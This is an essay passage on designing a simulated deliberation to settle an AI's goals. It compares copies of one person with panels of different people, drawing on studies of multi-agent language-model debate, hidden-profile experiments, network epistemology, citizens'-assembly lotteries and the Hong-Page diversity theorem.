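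Copies without roles can talk each other out of correct answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a model debate hard maths and science questions for three rounds, while other copies revised their answers alone. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Debate was less accurate than working alone in all six combinations of model and question type, although two of the differences could have been due to chance. One model, Ministral, got 20.7% of the hard maths problems right after debating and 48.3% after working alone.

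The debaters often failed to choose the right answer even when one of them had it. On the science questions, at least one of Ministral's ten copies had the right answer 81.0% of the time, but the team's vote was right only 62.0% of the time. Copies adopted the most common answer from the previous round up to 85.5% of the time, depending on the model and task. This is discouraging for the example of the misread rainfall record, where only one copy out of 500 noticed the mistake. That copy's discovery of the right heading is useful only if the other 499 check the page themselves instead of adopting the most common answer.

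Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the models had confirmed each other's false assumptions. In another 17, one model had given the correct answer, but the final step missed it.

### Variety and weaker members

The obvious alternative to giving one model several roles is to use several models. The results seem disappointing at first, but mixing models both makes the members' errors less similar and usually brings in members weaker than the best one.

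Some algebra separates the two effects. Suppose the best judge's typical error is 1 and a weaker judge's is k. Their errors correlate at m, while the errors of two copies of the best judge correlate at c. The average of two copies then has an error variance of (1 + c)/2, and the average of the mixed pair has a variance of (1 + k² + 2mk)/4. The mixed pair is more accurate if:

k² + 2mk < 1 + 2c

In their separate study of rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič found error correlations of about 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. With those figures for c and m, the mixed pair is more accurate as long as k is below about 1.19. Adding a different model is then better than adding another copy of the best one only if the different model's typical error is less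 than about 19% larger than the best model's.

Ferreira and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale, using 80 teams of three different models. Teams of three strong models were right 93.7% of the time, teams of three middling ones 87.0%, and teams of three weak ones 75.6%. After they controlled for the strength of the members, including more model families made no difference. They also compared debate with voting, and voting was about one point better. Because both methods used the same mixture of models, this comparison is evidence against debate but not against mixing models.

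Mixing models did have benefits. On some knowledge questions, teams of weak and middling models beat their own best member by 10 points or more, though asking the best member nine times would have produced part of that gain. Mixed teams also corrected 63.7% of the wrong majorities from their first round, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. That may be because a strong model outvoted by two weaker ones can often correct them, while a team of copies has no stronger member to do so.

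Li and colleagues' mixed teams also look better when compared with the average team of identical models. In ordinary debate on text questions, a team of three different models scored 72.9%, the same as the best identical team, while the three kinds of identical team averaged about 68.6% on the same questions. Variety seems to have added around four points, enough to make up for including weaker members. A designer who didn't know which model was best would have done well to mix them.

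### From language models to copied people

The models in these experiments are far weaker than today's strongest. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because strong ones already get nearly everything right on such tests, leaving debate little to improve. They suspect that staying in character uses up some of a small model's limited capacity. Personas did less harm to more capable models, and the largest one they tested, Llama 4 Scout, scored 4 points higher on academic questions and 2 points higher on common sense with varied personas than with nine separate answers, though that is only one model. Li and colleagues' results are no clearer, since forced disagreement did much less harm to a model with 14 billion parameters than to one with 8 billion, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 6 points.

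This drawback probably won't apply to a copied engineer, because people can argue the other side of a case without forgetting how to do arithmetic. A designer would also choose roles that suit the question, and Ferreira and colleagues did not test such roles. The limit on knowledge should apply to people as much as to models, because it depends only on the copies having started with the same mind. It would last until the copies had learned different things.

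Conformity is harder to predict. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame it partly on training that rewards language models for agreeing with users. Copies of a person have had no such training, but the engineer is likely to find another copy's reasoning persuasive because it is exactly how she would reason. She could also remind herself that agreement between copies is weak evidence, which nothing in these experiments gave the models a reason to take into account. Whichever tendency is stronger, the designer can limit conformity by collecting every copy's answer before any discussion and requiring somebody to answer each objection before the group votes it down.

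Time is the largest difference. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a model had room for a few hundred words on each maths problem and saw only short extracts from the others' reasoning. The students in the human experiments had minutes. A copy could spend a year as the residents' advocate, and no experiment shows what that would do. It might get bored and put less effort into the role, as the personas in Nguyen and colleagues' debates faded after two rounds. Or it might come to believe what it was arguing. It would then affect its listeners as the sincere dissenters in Nemeth and colleagues' research did, but its vote would no longer be a reliable sign of what the engineer values.

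The comparison between copies and a panel would also change if the template person were much better than the available alternatives. If the errors of the engineer's copies correlate at 0.8 and her errors correlate with other people's at 0.3, the same inequality shows that another person would be a better partner for her than a second copy unless that person's typical error was more than about 1.34 times hers. A good role might lower the correlation between the copies. If it fell to 0.6 without making them less accurate, the limit would drop to about 1.21, and fewer outsiders would be worth including.

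Value questions may have no error to reduce, so the creative tasks are a better guide to them than the maths problems. In the creative tasks, lasting roles widened the range of proposals without lowering their quality. The engineer's copies might likewise think of more ways to treat the valley fairly, such as moving the whole village together or building a smaller dam upstream, but they would still choose between these as the engineer would.

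## Giving the copies different information

A role can't give a copy knowledge that the engineer lacks, but the designer can. One copy could study the river's flood records, another the soil under the dam, and a third the villagers' letters. They would then disagree because they had seen different evidence, and they could settle much of the disagreement by sharing it. But giving the copies different information exposes only some of the engineer's mistakes.

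### Evidence and interpretation

People can disagree because they have different evidence or because they interpret the same evidence differently. At first, copies given different files disagree only because they have different evidence.

Suppose the designer wants to know the average height of the river's yearly flood. The true average is 6 metres, and individual years vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Floods from 400 years have left lines of debris along the valley. The engineer assumes each line marks the height of the water, but waves threw the debris half a metre above it.

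If 16 copies study 25 lines each, their estimates will centre on 6.5 metres and typically differ from that by 1/√25 = 0.2 metres. Pooling all 400 lines reduces this sampling error to 1/√400 = 0.05 metres, but it does not reduce the half-metre mistake or any other error that the copies share. The differences between their separate estimates give no sign of that mistake.

One copy with enough time to study all 400 lines would have reached the same answer, so dividing the evidence this way saves time but doesn't make the conclusion more accurate.

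Giving the copies different information can do more if the designer divides the evidence by kind. Suppose half the copies get 200 debris lines and the other half get 200 years of readings from a water gauge. The first group will estimate about 6.5 metres and the second about 6. Sampling error would typically produce a gap of only 0.1 metres, so a gap of 0.5 suggests that at least one group is misreading its evidence. A single copy with both sources might also have noticed the discrepancy, but if she had studied the debris first, she might have decided that the gauge was faulty.

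### When sharing everything stops the search

Deliberators often choose which evidence to collect, and sharing results too freely can lead them all to make the same bad choice. The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrated this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) with four hypothetical medical researchers comparing an old, well-understood treatment with a new one that might be better or worse. Their probabilities that the new one is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one.

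The new treatment really is better, but both experiments happen to go slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so a researcher who hears of one multiplies her odds by 0.4/0.6. The most hopeful researcher began with odds of 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. After both results they are:

1.94 × (2/3)² = 0.86

The most hopeful researcher's probability that the new treatment is better falls to 0.46. The other three researchers' probabilities fall to 0.32, 0.30 and 0.18, so all four now prefer the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment by working on the old one, so they will never discover their mistake. The chance of two misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most hopeful researcher had heard only about her own experiment, her probability would have been about 0.56, and she would have tested the new treatment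 again.

Zollman then simulated larger groups of researchers, who started with random beliefs and all updated them by the same rule. In some groups the researchers formed a circle and each saw only her two neighbours' results, while in others each saw everyone's results. The circle settled on the better treatment more often, because a run of bad luck misled only a few researchers while others kept testing. But the groups that shared all their results settled much faster. Zollman found the same trade-off across all possible networks of three to six researchers.

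Something similar seems to have happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a doctor reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The doctor had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Researchers did not take the idea seriously again for decades, and those who eventually argued for it won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

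Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that limited communication helps only in a narrow range of cases. Zollman had given the old option a 50% success rate and the better one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups also benefited less from limited communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the circle was always right but took 1,977.

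Withholding results helps mainly when the options are hard to tell apart and data are scarce. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies, such as having some members keep testing the less promising option, or requiring more data before anyone abandons it. These preserve disagreement without hiding evidence. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that anything that keeps scientists working on different theories can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful one.

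Unlike Zollman's researchers, copies all start with the same belief. If the engineer gives the new option a probability of 0.51, all her copies will test it, but at 0.49 none of them ever will. Suppose four copies start at 0.51 and run one experiment each, with results as informative as those in Zollman's example. If they share everything, they will all drop the new option when at least three results go against it (a probability of about 18%). If each sees only her own result, they will all drop it only when all four results go against it (under 3%). A copy who is still testing can later persuade the others to resume, if they eventually talk.

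An experiment with language models suggests that starting copies in different places may matter more than who talks to whom. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, had 16 instances of one model search a grid for the point with the highest score over 15 rounds. Each instance could see the choices and scores of three others. Of 7,680 first guesses, 7,677 were at the exact centre of the grid, so the instances almost always learned no more from their first guesses than one would have learned alone. Adding an instruction to pick the first point at random raised the average score by 9.4 points out of 100. Changing which instances could see each other never made a difference of more than 3 points.

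With the random start, networks that spread information faster did slightly better, as they had when people played the same game. This is the opposite of Zollman's result. The games differ in that every choice in the grid game provides information. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) also found that either faster or slower networks can do better, depending on how members learn from each other.

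Zollman's work built on an older question from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who asked in 1990 how science keeps some people working on theories that they expect to fail. Kitcher called this the division of cognitive labour. His answer was that credit goes to whoever succeeds first, so an ambitious scientist may do well to pick an unpopular theory. Copies might manage without rewards. The engineer could decide before she is copied that ten of her hundred copies will keep testing whichever option looks worse, and each copy would remember why she had agreed to it.

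### Facts that only one member knows

Once the copies have gathered different facts, they still have to share them, which ordinary groups are surprisingly bad at. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explained why with a group of three who must choose between A and B. Seven facts favour A and four equally good ones favour B. All three members know the four facts for B and the same one fact for A, and each also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each therefore sees four facts for B and three for A, and prefers B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because only someone with all the facts can see that A is better.

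The group may not discover through discussion that A is better, because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up than one that a single member knows. Suppose each member mentions each fact they know with a probability of 0.3. The probability that a fact comes up is then 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, if all three members know it, and 0.3 if only one does. On average the group will hear 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, although there are seven facts for A and four for B. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which favours B further. In a group of 100, a fact that everyone knows is almost certain to come up, but the probability for a fact that one member knows is still 0.3.

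Stasser and Titus tested this with students who read about three candidates for student president and then met in groups of four. The best candidate had eight good points, and the others had four each. In one version, each student saw only two of the best candidate's good points but all of the bad ones. Together, the members of each group had all the information, but they still tended to choose the candidate most of them had preferred before the discussion.

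This result has held up well. According to *Quality of group decisions by board members*, a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies found that groups often failed to share what only one member knew and stuck with the option most members had preferred beforehand. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much of this unshared information it discussed.

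However, mentioning every fact may not be enough. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) gave people part of the evidence, let them form a preference, and then showed them all of it. Many kept their first preference. The researchers compared these results with real groups and estimated that almost half of all groups would fail even if they exchanged everything. People seem to look harder for flaws in facts that contradict what they already think. If the designer divides the evidence among the copies, they can therefore still interpret it differently after pooling it.

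### Whether copies would pool better

Copies have the same motives and know each other well, and their familiarity seems more likely to help than their shared motives. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid people for choosing the best option, which made their preferences much more alike, but the groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, had groups solve a crime. When members held different clues, groups that included people who knew each other were the most likely to name the right suspect.

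Researchers can use language models to test groups of identical members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested groups of instances of the same model on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Across 15 models, groups that had to pool their facts were right 30.1% of the time, while single instances with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, though each group size had its own set of tasks.

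The models could use the facts once they had them. When Li, Naito and Shirado made every instance of GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, list everything it knew in its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93%. Accuracy reached 80% with a milder procedure, in which each instance spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong before weighing the evidence and voting.

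By default, nobody told these instances that the others had different facts. A copy of the engineer would be in a better position if she knew that all the copies were identical this morning and that each then received a different file, because she would know that the others lacked everything in her own file. But this knowledge may not be enough. In a smaller test on three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 about the difference raised its accuracy from 23% to 37%, and telling it to share everything raised it to 47%. Requiring the copies to disclose what they know seems safer than relying on them to volunteer it.

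The designer can also counter first preferences in a way no ordinary committee can, by starting a new copy of the engineer from the original recording after the others have pooled their files and giving her everything at once. She has no earlier verdict on the files to defend. In a test with people, Li, Naito and Shirado found that individuals who had all the facts from the start chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 39% for members of groups that had to pool them. But the new copy would still mistake the debris lines for the height of the water, because that error is in the recording.

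### Exploring a dangerous idea in quarantine

Some information may be too dangerous to share with every copy. An unsound argument could change the values of anyone who thinks it through, and copies who deliberate for centuries may well come across one. If they share everything, it will reach all of them. In Carlsmith's ghost civilizations, a crowd of copies therefore watches over an explorer while she tries something that might lead her astray.

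A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested a stricter version. A supervising copy asks many explorers to enter a secure room, which then locks. They follow the risky line of thought and write down their conclusion. The supervisor reads it only if every explorer passes a lie-detector test while stating that they found no "memetic hazard", meaning an idea that harms people who think about it. The commenter added that the explorers should live well inside the simulation even if they can never again affect anything outside it.

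A lie detector catches only people who know that they are lying. Someone converted by the egoist novel will sincerely report that she found an insight and no hazard, so she will pass. Requiring all 20 explorers to pass adds little protection against this, because they are copies, and an argument that converts one will probably convert the rest. If each corrupted explorer instead had an independent 50% chance of beating the test, the chance that all 20 would beat it would be about one in a million.

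A better test would cover things that the explorers cannot redescribe so easily. The supervisor could give them the hundred moral questions she answered before they went in and compare the answers. A large change would be a warning but not proof of corruption, because a real moral insight would also change the answers. If she rejects every conclusion that comes with changed values, the quarantine will keep out moral progress along with the hazards.

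The supervisor is another weak point. She has the same mind as the explorers, so an argument that misled them can probably mislead her. Until she hears it, she can still judge the explorers by the values they all shared at the start. But to find out whether the argument is sound she would have to read it, which would expose her to the same risk of being misled.

Whether she can check the explorers' conclusion without reading their reasoning depends on the question. If they conclude that water will seep under the dam at a certain depth, she can order a test drilling. But no test can check a conclusion that the villagers' attachment to their homes doesn't matter, so she has to trust the explorers, dismiss them, or expose herself to their reasoning.

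Copies do make one useful check possible. Carlsmith considers the idea that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked for any message. The designer could have the same skilled persuader write one case for the explorers' conclusion and one against it, and give each to 50 new copies. If both groups end up convinced, the persuader's skill probably convinced them. Carlsmith notes that the test is imperfect. People come to love whichever town they grew up in, for example, and few would call that brainwashing. The test could also miss an argument that corrupts people through its particular content, because no opposite version would work equally well.

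### What to divide, when to pool and what to keep common

The designer should divide evidence where comparing the results could reveal a mistake, as with the debris lines and the gauge, or where some of the evidence may be dangerous. Otherwise, if there is time, it is simpler to let every copy read everything. Each copy also needs the background to understand her own file. If somebody moved the gauge in 1950 and the note about it is in another copy's file, the copy reading the gauge records will misread every later entry.

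When the copies pool, they should exchange evidence and not only verdicts. Suppose three copies each start out 20% sure that the dam will hold, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each then finds a separate, independent piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the dam will hold as if it won't. Each copy's odds rise to 3 to 4, or 43%, so all three vote that the dam will fail. But the three pieces together give:

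1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

At these odds, the dam has an 87% chance of holding. The unanimous vote was wrong because it counted the copies' original doubt three times.

The best time for the copies to pool their findings depends on what they are doing. If the evidence already exists, they gain little by waiting once each has finished her own file, but some delay helps if they are still searching for ideas. Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, describes an experiment in which people who always saw each other's answers explored too little, while people who saw them every third round explored on their own and still copied good answers. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that groups of language models produced more varied research proposals, of nearly the same quality, when members first wrote alone or worked in separate subgroups.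 Copies may need to work apart for longer than people do, because their first ideas will be so alike.

All the copies should share the question, the units, the definitions and a list of which copy has which file throughout the deliberation. The list lets the others ask for a fact that its holder has not thought to mention. The designer should also keep the original recording of the engineer out of the deliberation, because new copies can consider the pooled evidence without already having a preference only if the recording has not changed.

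## Choosing the template or the panel

The examples so far took the engineer as given, but in practice someone would have to choose her. A parliament of copies depends entirely on that one choice. A panel of different people spreads the risk of a bad choice, but the designer has to choose every member and needs a rule for doing so.

### One choice or nine

Suppose 10% of candidates have a serious defect that an ordinary interview would miss, such as a streak of cruelty that comes out only when nobody can stop them. If the designer picks one candidate at random and copies her, there is a 10% chance that every member of the parliament has the defect. If the designer instead picks nine candidates independently, the chance that exactly k of them have it is:

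C(9, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(9 − k)

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of nine. Adding the terms for k = 5 to 9 gives 0.09%, so a defective majority on the panel is about a hundred times less likely than a defective parliament. But the panel has a 61% chance (1 − 0.9^9) of including at least one defective member. The safer design therefore depends on how many defective members it takes to do serious harm.

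| Defective members needed to do harm | Risk with a panel of nine | Risk with copies of one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3% | 10% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 10% |

A single member could do harm if they could falsify the final report or persuade the rest. If members can act only by voting, the designer can choose the number in the left-hand column. Suppose a plan needs seven votes out of nine, and sound members always vote against harmful plans. A harmful plan then passes only if at least seven members are defective, which has a probability of about three in a million. Three defective members could block a good plan, and the chance of having at least three is 5.3%. This seems a good trade if the AI does nothing drastic when the panel is deadlocked. No voting rule protects a parliament of copies, because all the voters share any defect.

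The panel's low figures also depend on the nine choices being independent. Suppose there is an 8 in 9 chance that the designer's selection method works well and 5% of the people it selects are defective, and a 1 in 9 chance that it works badly and 50% are defective. Each panel member still has a 10% chance of being defective, but the chance of a defective majority rises from 0.09% to 5.6%. A panel may therefore be much less of a safeguard than it looks if one person chose all nine members using one theory of good character.

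One advantage of a single template is that the designer can test that person more thoroughly. If one candidate in ten is defective, and each test catches a defective candidate half the time and never rejects a sound one, someone who passes nine tests has only a 0.02% chance of being defective. If the designer instead gives nine panel members one test each, each member who passes has a 5.3% chance of being defective, and there is a 39% chance that at least one of the nine is. But repeated testing helps only with defects that tests can reveal. If half of the defective candidates have defects that no test can detect, someone who passes nine tests still has about a 5% chance of being defective. Some defects probably are like this, since nobody has ever spent a century deciding what a powerful AI should do, and no test can show how a person would behave in that position.

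### Ability and character

Soon after Christiano published the 2012 proposal, a reader asked how intelligent the modelled person would have to be. A village fool would presumably fail, even with centuries to think and a powerful computer, and it isn't obvious that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed.

Extra time makes up for slowness, but not for an inability to tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose that in each round of revision a thinker corrects a share f of the mistakes in her theory and introduces m new ones. The number of mistakes then settles at m/f. Someone who corrects 30% and adds three ends up with about ten mistakes, whether she works for a hundred years or a thousand. Someone who corrects 60% and adds one ends up with fewer than two. This model has no sharp threshold of ability, but below some level too many mistakes remain, however long the thinker works. Extra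 copies help only if they raise f or lower m, for instance by checking each other's work.

The level also depends on the task, and is lower if the person only has to pass the question on to everyone else. A panel can include members who would fail on their own, as long as the others can recognise when those members are right.

Character is harder to judge than ability, because ability shows in a person's past work, while some faults appear only when there is an opportunity. The engineer may be patient with people partly because she wants to keep her job and stay on good terms with her colleagues, and a simulation could remove both reasons. The best evidence would come from times when she had power over others and thought nobody was watching, but few records of such times exist. Faults short of wickedness can matter too. If she can't bear to abandon a conclusion she has announced, a thousand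 copies of her may defend the first conclusion they agree on.

Whoever chooses the template strongly influences the result. A chooser who mistakes confidence for wisdom will pick a confident person, and the developers of an AI may well pick somebody who thinks as they do. If a committee chooses instead, someone still has to pick the committee. Still, recognising a trustworthy person is probably easier than answering the questions she will face. The designer could also let several unrelated groups each strike names off a list. If each of five groups has an independent 30% chance of spotting a given defect, the chance that at least one spots it is 83%. However, groups will also strike off good candidates whom they merely dislike.

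### Self-nomination and consent

It would be a mistake to take whoever comes forward, because the chance to shape the future will attract people who want power. Suppose that defective candidates are five times as likely as sound ones to put themselves forward. The defective share of the volunteers is then:

(0.1 × 5)/(0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 36%

A panel protects very well against a rare defect but does little against a common one. If the share of volunteers with a defect rises from 10% to 36%, so does the risk that copying a random volunteer produces a defective parliament. The risk of a defective majority on a nine-person panel rises about 200-fold, from 0.09% to 18%.

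This is hard to avoid because nobody should copy a person's mind without permission, so every member of either group is to some extent a volunteer. The designer can at least approach people who haven't applied, and might prefer those who agree with some reluctance. But some of the best candidates will refuse, perhaps because they know how easily they could be wrong.

The engineer's consent may not last either. Every copy would remember agreeing to take part, but one that has deliberated for a century might want to stop. If copies are free to leave, the ones who stay will again be those who most want the job. The same is true of a panel, where departures would also change which people are represented.

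### Appointment, lotteries and quotas

The most familiar way to fill a panel is to appoint experts. On a factual question, such as whether the dam would survive a flood, the designer can check candidates' records and choose those who have been right before. But a good record in hydrology is no evidence of kindness, and there is no agreed record of success on value questions. Experts who trained together also tend to share mistakes, and whoever appoints the panel can indirectly choose the outcome.

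A lottery takes most of this power away. Many governments now convene citizens' assemblies, panels of randomly chosen residents who deliberate on a policy question. Two of these in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes how organisers choose the members. They invite thousands of people at random and draw the panel from those who agree, typically 2 to 5%. Some groups, such as college graduates, agree more often than others, so the organisers set quotas that roughly match the population. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age, education and other features.

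Quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of a place, but some ways of meeting them are much fairer than others. Suppose a panel of two must have one man and one woman, and exactly one graduate. The pool contains nine women and three men without degrees, plus one woman and one man with degrees. The organisers can pair the female graduate with one of the three men, or the male graduate with one of the nine women. If they toss a coin to decide, each of the three men has a 1 in 6 chance of a place and each of the nine women only 1 in 18. If they choose the second option three-quarters of the time, all twelve non-graduates have a 1 in 12 chance, and no other method gives the least favoured volunteer a better one.

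Real pools allow far too many panels to list. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and finds the fairest probabilities for drawing one of them. The fairest probabilities make the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. The algorithm then adds whichever new panel would improve fairness most, and repeats this until no panel would help. The organisers draw one panel at random using the resulting probabilities.

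On data from ten real assemblies, this method was substantially fairer than an older, widely used one in nine cases. One assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. The older method gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while the new one gave everybody at least 2.6%. The volunteers whom the older method almost never chose had many features that were over-represented in the pool. Organisers can also hold the draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, they listed 1,000 panels and used lottery machines to draw a three-digit number, and volunteers could look up how many of the panels they were on. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) studied this kind of lottery further. A public draw would help a designer whom outsiders suspect of packing the panel.

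However, quotas correct only for the features that organisers measure. Suppose half of the population distrusts AI, and 1% of these people agree to have their minds copied, compared with 5% of everyone else. Only one volunteer in six will distrust AI, even if the quotas for age, sex and education are met exactly. The organisers could add a quota for distrust, but the distrustful people who agree to be copied are probably the least distrustful of them. A lottery also doesn't screen out hidden defects. The designer could test the volunteers before the draw, but that would give the testers some of the power that the lottery was supposed to remove.

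### When a random group beats the best

Even a designer who cares only about accuracy might prefer a random group to the best individuals. The usual argument for this comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their theorem concerns a pool of problem solvers looking for the best of a finite set of solutions. It rests on these assumptions:

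1. All solvers value the solutions in the same way, and exactly one solution is best.
2. From any starting point, a solver ends at a solution that is at least as good, and would go no further if she started again from there.
3. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
4. For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool would move on from it.
5. One solver has a better average result than any other.
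6. A group gets stuck only where all its members are stuck.

The designer draws solvers at random from this pool and can draw the same one more than once. With probability one, there are group sizes N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, for which a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers does better than a group of the N₁ individually best solvers from N random draws.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example of how this can happen, with four solutions and three solvers. The table shows which solution each solver reaches from each starting point.

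| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best individual, with an average result of 0.75, while the other two average about 0.69. But solver 1 gets stuck at b, and so does any number of copies. Solver 2 can move the group from b to c, and solver 1 can then move it to d. Together they reach the best solution from every start. Romaniega claims that no group without solver 1 can do better than solver 1 in this example. This seems mistaken, because solvers 2 and 3 together reach at least c from every start and average 0.81.

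A random group can beat the best solvers because the best solvers are all the same. If the designer draws enough solvers, solver 1 will come up so often that copies of her fill the top group. Hong and Page describe this as an artefact of using a finite set of solutions, and say that in a more general version the best solvers are similar but not necessarily identical. But the finite version is the relevant one for a designer choosing between copies and a panel, because its top group consists entirely of copies.

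They also ran a simulation in which the best solvers differed from each other. The possible solutions were 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step sizes from 1 to 12 and kept moving clockwise by whichever led to a higher value. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, and groups of ten random solvers reached 94.53. The random solvers were not much worse individually. In one typical run, the best solver in the pool scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

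### Thompson's critique and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She pointed out that the theorem is false as originally stated. Assumption 4 requires only that somebody moves on from each inferior solution, and that person might move to another of equal value, so the group could cycle between solutions without improving. Requiring all solutions to have different values fixes this.

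Thompson argued that the theorem, once corrected, is trivial. If you throw a die 50 times to choose a random group from six solvers, the group will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption always succeed together. If you instead throw the die 10,000 times and keep the 50 best solvers drawn, they will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The random group therefore wins. The result also doesn't apply to hiring 50 people from a thousand applicants, because there is only one of each applicant.

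For a simulated deliberation, the most important objection to the theorem is that it assumes the copies are not organised at all. Under its assumptions, a million copies of a solver achieve exactly what one does. Thompson compares them to ten copies of an algorithm that paint the same wall of a house ten times. Romaniega imagines creating 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao by magic to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famously hard question about fluid flow. If the assumptions held, 99 of the copies would be useless, but in reality they could divide the work. The engineer's copies could do the same, and could also start from different conditions or take different roles. The theorem therefore can't show that a panel beats a well-organised parliament of copies.

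Replies to Thompson have mostly defended the simulation. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called the criticisms of the theorem incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, but thought the discussion of randomness valuable. Thompson had rerun the simulation, found that groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than typical random groups, and concluded that randomness explained the result. However, the measure of diversity, taken from the original paper, compared step sizes position by position, so it treated a solver with steps 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with steps 3, 1 and 2, although both use the same steps. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defended diversity as the cause, and Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, noted that some diverse groups regularly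 beat random ones. When Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the original comparison with groups of nine, the random group won 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

But Grim and colleagues also found that the result depends on what counts as ability. When every solution has an unrelated random value, a solver who does well on one problem is no more likely than anyone else to do well on the next, so the "best" solvers are only the luckiest. Grim and colleagues then gave neighbouring solutions similar values, so that skill carried over, as it does for real experts. In these versions, groups of experts typically beat random groups, though the result also depended on how members worked together and how many methods were available.

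*Revisiting Plato's Cave*, a systematic review by Landemore and Sakai (2024), similarly concludes that the models generally support including diverse people but support relying on experts in some contexts. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) are more sceptical in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability but think the original models can't show when. Judging the dam's flood risk seems closer to the problems where skill carries over, since someone who has judged many rivers well will probably judge the next one well.

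Two of the assumptions matter especially for an AI's goal. One is that all solvers value solutions in the same way, which people may not do on a value question. The other is that no solver ever makes a solution worse, which excludes a defective member who can do harm alone. Romaniega proved an opposite theorem, in which a group chosen for ability outperforms a diverse one, by allowing members to disagree and slightly reducing the diverse group's ability. Romaniega does not claim that this theorem describes real groups either, only that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion.

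### Choosing members for their differences

The solvers in Romaniega's table still suggest a useful rule for a designer: choose each new member for what she would add to the group. Solvers 2 and 3 have the same average when they work alone, so individual scores give a designer no reason to prefer either. But solver 2 gets solver 1 unstuck, whereas solver 3 never improves on anything that solver 1 can reach.

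This matters less when members' contributions simply add up. In Mayo-Wilson's example, a coach choosing a relay team should obviously pick the fastest runners. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities and ability mattered more for hard technical problems.

To follow the rule, the designer has to know where the engineer gets stuck. Problems with known answers can reveal some of these places, but a value question may have no answer to check against. Demographic quotas are only a rough substitute for this knowledge. Hong and Page wrote about differences in how people represent and search for solutions, which they distinguish from differences in identity, such as race, gender and age. A young woman and an old man who studied under the same professor may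 get stuck in the same place.

Choosing panel members for their differences also gives the designer a lot of discretion. She may pick people whose disagreements she finds interesting and leave out those whose views she can't take seriously, even though they may notice what she has missed. She could reduce this risk by setting quotas for training and ways of reasoning as well as for demographic groups, and then drawing the members by lot. She would still decide which differences to count.

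### The cost of each extra person

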